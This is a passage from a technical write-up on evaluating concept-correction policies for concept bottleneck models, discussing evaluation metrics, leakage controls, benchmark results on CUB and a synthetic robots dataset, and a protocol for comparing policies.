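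The normalised area under an intervention curve is the average accuracy over all budgets, from no corrections to every concept. On CUB, which has 112 concepts, it gives the hundredth correction as much weight as the first. Suppose one policy is 10 percentage points more accurate than another at budgets of one to five corrections, and equally accurate at all others. Its area is larger by only 5 × 0.10 / 112 ≈ 0.004. The gap between the plain CBM and the post-hoc stochastic CBM of Hoffmann and colleagues is about three times as large, at 0.013. An expert who never corrects more than five concepts would still prefer the more accurate policy. Computing the area only up to a realistic budget avoids this problem.

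Areas under intervention curves are rarely comparable between papers. Some papers average the accuracy and others add it up, and a curve over 28 concept groups has a different horizontal axis from one over 112 concepts.

Another common summary is the number of corrections needed to halve the error, which depends on the model's initial error. If model A falls from 40% error to 20% after 5 corrections and model B falls from 20% to 10% after 12, model A scores better, even though its error after 5 corrections only matches model B's initial error. A model whose concepts leave out important information may also never halve its error, so the number may not exist.

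All of these measures use net accuracy, which combines labels that the corrections repaired with labels that they broke. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, report the two separately. They strengthened the concepts marked as present in each test image and ran the classification again. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, accuracy rose from 81.74% to 87.06%. On CUB it rose from 76.46% to 83.16%, a slightly larger net gain, but the edits did far more damage there:

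| | Wrong labels repaired | Right labels broken | Net gain in images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 41.08% | 2.67% | 2,660 |
| CUB | 60.67% | 9.92% | 388 |

On CUB, this amounts to roughly 830 labels repaired and 440 broken, or about one broken for every two repaired. A clinic might reject such a policy even though its accuracy curve rises, especially if doctors had already acted on the labels that changed.

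Shi and colleagues also ran a control in which they shuffled the concept labels, so that each image received about the same edits on the wrong concepts. Accuracy fell to 81.08% on ImageNet and 53.54% on CUB, which suggests that the gain depends on what the concepts mean. Part of the gain may also come from edits that reveal information about the true class, if the test labels were produced in the same way as the training labels. The training labels come from an object detector that searches only for concepts listed for the image's true class.

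### Gain over a black-box model

An improvement under correction doesn't show that the CBM was worth building. Skirzyński and colleagues therefore distinguish two quantities:

improvement = accuracy after corrections − accuracy of the same model before them

gain = accuracy after corrections − accuracy of a black-box model

The black-box model, a network trained end to end on the same images, reached about 88% accuracy on the robot pictures. When a perfect expert corrected every concept, one CBM rose from 84.5% to 92.0%, and another, with a different set of concepts, rose from 77.6% to 85.7%. The second CBM improved more (8.1 points against 7.5), but its gain was negative because it still scored below the black box. Someone who wanted only correct labels would have done better using the black box without an expert than using the second CBM with one.

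Gain also has a limitation, because the CBM receives human help and the black box receives none. A dermatologist could instead spend that time looking at the lesion and deciding whether to accept the black box's diagnosis. The robot task largely avoids this problem, because people can see every body part but can't easily name the robot's type. In medicine, a fair comparison would also include an expert who sees only the predicted label, as the sparrow and email studies did.

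### Reference policies

Most comparisons test a new policy against a random order and against a policy that uses information no real expert system would have. A policy can do worse than random order, as EUDTP did on some of the CUB models. But UCP beats random order by a wide margin on CUB with almost no extra computing, so a new policy that only outperforms random order may add nothing useful.

Many researchers use LCP, which corrects the concept with the largest actual error first, as the upper bound. It is an upper bound for concept accuracy in a plain CBM, because each correction can repair at most one concept and LCP corrects all the wrong concepts before any right ones. It isn't an upper bound for label accuracy, and Shin and colleagues warn that it may not be the best choice under joint training. The label predictor f has then never seen true concept values, so removing the largest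 concept error doesn't guarantee a better label.

An invented example shows how LCP can do harm. Suppose that joint training has led the concept predictor to give "white throat" a score of 0.8 on species A and 0.3 on species B, although both have white throats. Let f be

probability of species A = sigmoid(10 × score − 5).

The model gives a bird of species B a sum of −2 and a 12% probability of being species A, so it labels the bird correctly. The bird's throat score is off by 0.7. If no other concept has a larger error, LCP corrects the throat first and sets the score to 1. The sum rises to 5 and the probability of species A to 99%, so the model mislabels the bird. A policy that instead checked a concept whose correction left the label unchanged would beat LCP on this bird.

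Skyline, the label-using policy in the CooP experiments, avoids this mistake because it chooses concepts by their effect on the true label. It still chooses one step at a time, so it can miss two concepts that help only when corrected together. For small budgets, the exact ceiling can be found by trying every set. CUB has 98,280 possible sets of five concept groups. At the 0.03 milliseconds that Shin and colleagues measured for one run of f, trying them all would take about 3 seconds per photograph. For five individual concepts out of 112, there are 134 million sets, which would take over an hour per photograph. Even the exact ceiling is a loose upper bound for usable policies, since they don't know the label.

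### The horizontal axis under a shared budget

A value of 2 on the horizontal axis means two corrections on every input under equal allocation, but only an average of two per input under a shared budget. Suppose two policies each use 200 checks on 100 scans and reach 90% accuracy, but one spreads the checks over 80 scans and the other concentrates them on 20. They occupy the same point on the plot, yet they make different demands on the expert, and the second leaves four fifths of the patients without any human check. The difference would be visible if papers also reported the share of inputs with no check, the largest number of checks on one input and the error rate among unchecked inputs.

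The average also doesn't show how many images share the budget. Shin and colleagues ranked concepts across test images, and CUB has 5,794 of them. A clinic that ranks its scans every hour may have only ten to compare. With a batch of one, a shared budget is the same as equal allocation. The advantage of sharing therefore probably shrinks as batches get smaller, but a curve for one batch size can't show how quickly.

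Units can also differ between plots. In the same paper's main plots, the axis shows the number of corrected groups when experts answer by group under equal allocation, but the average number of corrected concepts under a shared budget. Since each group has about four concepts, the same number on the two axes can mean very different amounts of correction.

Other papers label the axis with the maximum number of corrections allowed instead of the number made. In the robot experiments of Skirzyński and colleagues, "up to 3 concepts" means that the expert may correct at most three concepts per robot, and the expert skips any robot whose label is unlikely to change. With automatically labelled concepts, one model received corrections on only about 5% of the robots, which partly explains why its accuracy hardly changed.

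### Policy and value-setting rule

A result for an intervention policy is incomplete without the rule used to set concept values, as the CUB results of Hoffmann and colleagues show. The table gives the normalised area under the label-accuracy curve for the plain CBM and three models with a covariance matrix shared by all inputs. The rules set a concept's probability to (almost) 0 or 1, set it to 0.05 or 0.95, or use the 5th or 95th percentile of the training predictions.

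| Model | UCP, 0 or 1 | UCP, 0.05 or 0.95 | UCP, percentile | Random, 0 or 1 | Random, 0.05 or 0.95 | Random, percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CBM | 0.955 | 0.951 | 0.955 | 0.893 | 0.885 | 0.893 |
| Stochastic CBM | 0.967 | 0.945 | 0.957 | 0.909 | 0.839 | 0.901 |
| Post-hoc stochastic CBM | 0.968 | 0.968 | 0.967 | 0.908 | 0.908 | 0.882 |
| Post-hoc, trained with interventions | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0.904 | 0.885 | 0.885 | 0.780 |

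The model trained with interventions comes first under UCP with the 0-or-1 rule. It comes last under UCP with the percentile rule, and also in random order with the 0-or-1 rule. The stochastic CBM ties with the best model in random order with the 0-or-1 rule, but is clearly the worst with 0.05 and 0.95. Almost any of the four models could look like the best choice if a paper reported only one of the six columns.

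The comparison between the policies is more stable. UCP beats random order in every row under every rule, but its lead ranges from 0.056 to 0.124. The models react so differently to the rules that a ranking on a dataset other than CUB could be quite different.

### How the data change the ranking

Real datasets differ in too many ways at once for a comparison to show why a policy works on one and fails on another. Shin and colleagues therefore generated data from three causal graphs, diagrams of which variables determine which others. The basic version has 100 concepts and 100 classes, with 100 examples per class. Each class has a fixed list of concept values, about 80% of them false, as in CUB. The input is a random mixture of the concept values plus noise.

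The classes are divided into subgroups of similar ones. All classes in a subgroup start from the same list of concept values, and each then reverses a different concept, so any two of them differ in exactly two concepts. The researchers varied one property at a time and corrected concepts in UCP order.

| Property | Low setting | High setting |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the input (0.5 or 2.0) | 2 corrections to halve the error | 17 corrections |
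| Concepts removed from the model (none or half) | No error left after all corrections | About 13% error left |
| Classes per subgroup (1 or 10) | 12 corrections to halve the error | 5 corrections |

At a noise level of 0.1, the model made almost no mistakes, so there was almost nothing to correct. How fast a policy seems can therefore depend on the images used to test it. The 13% error in the second row is the end of the curve, where the expert has corrected every concept in the model, so no policy could remove it.

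The third case simulated variation within a class, such as the few swans that are black, by reversing each concept at random with some probability. More variation raised the error both before and after correction. When noise or variation was extreme, all the practical scores fell further behind LCP.

Subgroup size changed how the policies ranked. With one class per subgroup, EUDTP, which selects concepts whose answers should make the label more certain, did worse than random order. With ten, it was the best policy apart from LCP, probably because the model can then narrow an input down to one subgroup but not to one of its ten near-identical classes. Only the concepts on which those classes differ can distinguish them, so the answers to these reduce the uncertainty most. A developer could estimate which case applies by counting how many classes differ from each other in only a few concepts.

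### Concepts that are out of sight

A simulated expert has to give a value for every concept, even one the photograph doesn't show. The 2020 bird experiments set the attributes of a hidden body part to zero, and Shin and colleagues describe the same practice in later work. They tested it on the CUB images for which the model had predicted every concept correctly. The label error rose with each intervention until it was more than seven times its original value, although corrections should have changed nothing on these images.

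For example, the black tern has black wings, and f has learned this from labels that apply to the whole species. If the wings are out of view, the procedure sets "black wings" to zero. This replaces a right value with a wrong one, because for f, zero means that the wings are some other colour.

This fault can distort a comparison between policies, because they don't select hidden parts equally often. Setting hidden concepts to zero probably penalises UCP more than random order, since UCP tends to select them. Copying the species-wide value has the opposite effect. A more realistic simulation would let the expert answer "not visible" and would then keep the model's prediction. It would still count the check against the budget, because looking for a hidden wing takes time.

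### Majority voting

A simulated expert who copies CUB's majority-voted labels is using information about the species, which is what the model has to predict. In the field, nobody could look up the majority value without already knowing the species.

Shin and colleagues repeated their experiment without majority voting and gave f an extra layer so that it could learn a more complicated relation between concepts and species. Correcting concepts in random or UCP order then never lowered the label error, and overall it raised the error. LCP helped at first, though less than it does with majority voting, and the error began to climb again after about ten corrections. The large savings reported for CUB therefore depend heavily on majority voting as a preprocessing step.

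A small experiment by Skirzyński and colleagues had more encouraging results. They trained a CBM on the first 25 bird species with all 312 attributes as the annotators had recorded them for each photograph. Correcting up to ten concepts raised accuracy only from 39.6% to 42.5%, but correcting all of them raised it to 70.6%. The two studies used different numbers of species and concepts and different selection rules, and the 25-species result comes from a single training run. Together they suggest that the first few corrections improve accuracy much less with individual annotations than with majority-voted ones.

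Majority voting also treats unusual members of a class unfairly, such as the few black terns with white underparts. The model tends to label these birds correctly only if it wrongly predicts black underparts, so an expert who truthfully answers "white" can make a correct label wrong. Shin and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a model that predicts people's occupations using race as one of its concepts. If most physicians in the data were white, the model might recognise an Asian person as a physician only if it misclassified their race. They concede that the example is somewhat exaggerated. Such a fault would barely affect overall accuracy, because by definition it affects few people.

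### The robots benchmark

With real images, it is hard to know whether a disappointing curve is due to the policy, the model or the concept labels. The robots benchmark of Skirzyński and colleagues, which belongs to the 2026 NeurIPS conference's track on evaluations and datasets, uses pictures whose true concepts and labelling rule are known. It has 7,680 different robots, in two types called Glorps and Drents. In the main version, each robot gets a score:

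- 6 points each for a closed mouth, a round body, a round head, antennae and triangular ears
- 8 points for pointy feet
- minus 3 points for knees and minus 2 for elbows
- minus 16.5 points for every robot

The probability of being a Glorp is sigmoid(4.2 × score). A robot with a closed mouth, a round body, a round head and none of the other listed features scores 1.5 and is almost certainly a Glorp. If it had knees, it would score −1.5 and almost certainly be a Drent. Knees therefore determine the likely label in some cases, but the CBM's concept predictor can't detect them in the small training images. Elbows also affect the label but aren't among the concepts, so the concepts always leave out a little information about the label.

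The researchers trained models on five sets of concepts. The "oracle" set contains seven concepts from the true rule. The "discovered" set imitates what annotators might list after seeing a limited sample. It replaces pointy or flat feet with the six foot shapes in the training data, while the test data contain ten. CLIP, a vision-language model that scores how well a text matches an image, supplied the labels for the third set. A language model wrote the concepts for one of the last two sets, and CLIP picked single words for the other.

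The next table gives the CBM's accuracy in percent with perfect corrections, averaged over ten training runs. For the three automatic sets, the model is a label-free CBM.

| Concept set | No corrections | Up to 1 | Up to 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 84.5 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 92.0 |
| Discovered | 77.6 | 83.5 | 84.5 | 85.7 |
| Discovered, labelled by CLIP | 71.9 | 60.8 | 57.3 | 53.6 |
| Written by a language model | 72.7 | 66.6 | 64.3 | 64.1 |
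| Words picked by CLIP | 74.2 | 71.1 | 68.6 | 68.4 |

The discovered set stays below the black box because 40% of the test robots have a foot shape that none of its concepts describes. The correct value of every foot concept for these robots is "no", which doesn't indicate whether their feet are pointy. With all concepts corrected, the CBM labelled 77% of these robots correctly and 92% of the others. A better policy couldn't close this gap. More complex models that pass extra image information to f didn't beat the black box either.

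On the three automatic sets, more corrections made the labels worse. The same happened on real data, where the researchers compared a CBM trained on human annotations with a label-free CBM:

| Dataset and concepts | No corrections | Up to 1 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derm7pt, annotated by clinicians | 69.0 | 72.5 | 83.8 |
| Derm7pt, label-free | 69.7 | 62.4 | 68.8 |
| CUB, 25 species, annotated by people | 39.6 | 43.6 | 70.6 |
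| CUB, 25 species, label-free | 84.8 | 83.6 | 44.5 |

On Derm7pt, the two models are almost equally accurate before correction, but their accuracies diverge when concepts are corrected. The label-free bird model is much more accurate than the other bird model before correction, but it loses almost half of its accuracy when every concept is set to its true value.

### Giving a model its own answers

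Accuracy could fall after a correct answer because the true value misleads f, or because replacing the predicted score removes information that f was using. To separate these causes, Skirzyński and colleagues repeated the interventions with the model's own predictions, rounded to yes or no. If a model gives "round head" a score of 0.8, the simulated expert answers "yes". Rounding doesn't change whether the model predicts yes or no for a concept, and the policy selects the same robots and concepts as before, so any change in accuracy comes from replacing the score.

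The figures below are changes in percentage points on the selected robots only, averaged over the three budgets. CEM is the model that represents each concept with two vectors.

| Concept set | CBM, own answers | CBM, true values | CEM, own answers | CEM, true values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.0 | +25.4 | −16.4 | +18.0 |
| Discovered | 0.0 | +27.7 | −18.0 | +9.3 |
| Discovered, labelled by CLIP | −11.3 | −14.7 | −3.6 | −1.0 |
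| Written by a language model | −7.8 | −7.8 | −5.1 | −3.7 |
| Words picked by CLIP | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.3 | −4.1 |

On the oracle and discovered concepts, the plain CBM performs no worse when its own predictions are fed back in, and much better when it is given the true values. On the two sets in the bottom rows, the true values reduce performance exactly as much as the model's own predictions do. The researchers conclude that these models rely on leakage, which any intervention removes. The control can't completely rule out that a poor rule for setting values also contributes, because the label-free CBM replaces each score with a percentile of its training values.

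The CEM results show why the control is also useful for models that improve. Replacing CEM's vectors on the oracle concepts lowers the score by 16.4 points before the expert contributes any information, but the true values more than make up for this. A policy that selects many concepts the model already predicts correctly would cause that loss repeatedly.

Deliberately wrong answers also test whether the label depends on the concepts. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* plots curves for correct and corrupted values on CUB, CelebA and AwA2. A model that bypassed its concepts would not respond to either. According to the paper, a strong response is consistent with less bypassing but does not directly measure leakage. Each curve comes from one training run, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

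Accuracy before correction is a poor guide to how much a model gains from correction or how accurate it ends up. In a further robot test, the researchers prevented the CBM from using knees as evidence against a Glorp, a restriction that a well-meaning practitioner might impose. The restricted model was more accurate without corrections, because it no longer relied on a concept that it couldn't detect. But correcting every concept raised its accuracy by only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 for the unrestricted model, so it ended up less accurate.

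Class balance also affects the comparison. In a version where 87.5% of the robots are Glorps, a model called ProbCBM scored 87.5% both without corrections and with up to one per robot, which is what it would score by labelling every robot a Glorp. The plain CBM scored 83.9% without corrections and 95.2% with up to one per robot.

### A protocol for comparing two policies

Suppose a team wants to know whether ECTP is better than UCP for photographs of birds. The following procedure would avoid most of the problems described above.

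1. Train the model at least five times from different random starts, and run both policies on the same trained models. Include one model whose f learned from true concepts and one trained jointly.
2. Use each photograph's own annotations for the answers. When a part is out of sight, keep the prediction and count the check.
3. Give each model its own rounded predictions before testing either policy. If accuracy falls, report the loss next to every later result.
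4. Choose the value-setting rule on validation data and use it for both policies. Repeat the comparison with a second rule.
5. Fix a few realistic budgets in advance, such as 1, 3, 5 and 10 questions per photograph, and count group questions and single questions separately. Convert them into expert time if the policies favour different concepts.
6. Run equal allocation and a shared budget as separate experiments. For the shared budget, state the batch size and how the checks were spread over the photographs.
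7. Add random order, averaged over several draws, and a label-using search as references. Draw the accuracy of a black-box model as a horizontal line.
8. At each budget, report repaired and broken labels separately, and give the error for each class and for unusual members of a class.
9. Repeat the test with an expert whose error rate differs from concept to concept, and on a second dataset with a different number of near-identical classes.
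10. Compare the policies photograph by photograph, and repeat this for every training run.

The last step makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose that, with five questions each, ECTP and UCP disagree on 300 of the 5,794 CUB test photographs, with ECTP right on 170 and UCP right on 130. ECTP then leads by 40 photographs, or 0.7 percentage points. Counting only the disagreements gives a standard error of √300 / 5,794, or 0.3 points, so the lead is more than twice the standard error. If the team treated the two results as separate samples with about 90% accuracy each, the standard error would be nearly 0.6 points, and the same lead could easily be chance. This calculation accounts only for variation due to the choice of photographs. If ECTP led in three of the five training runs and trailed in the other two, the team would still have no good reason to prefer it.
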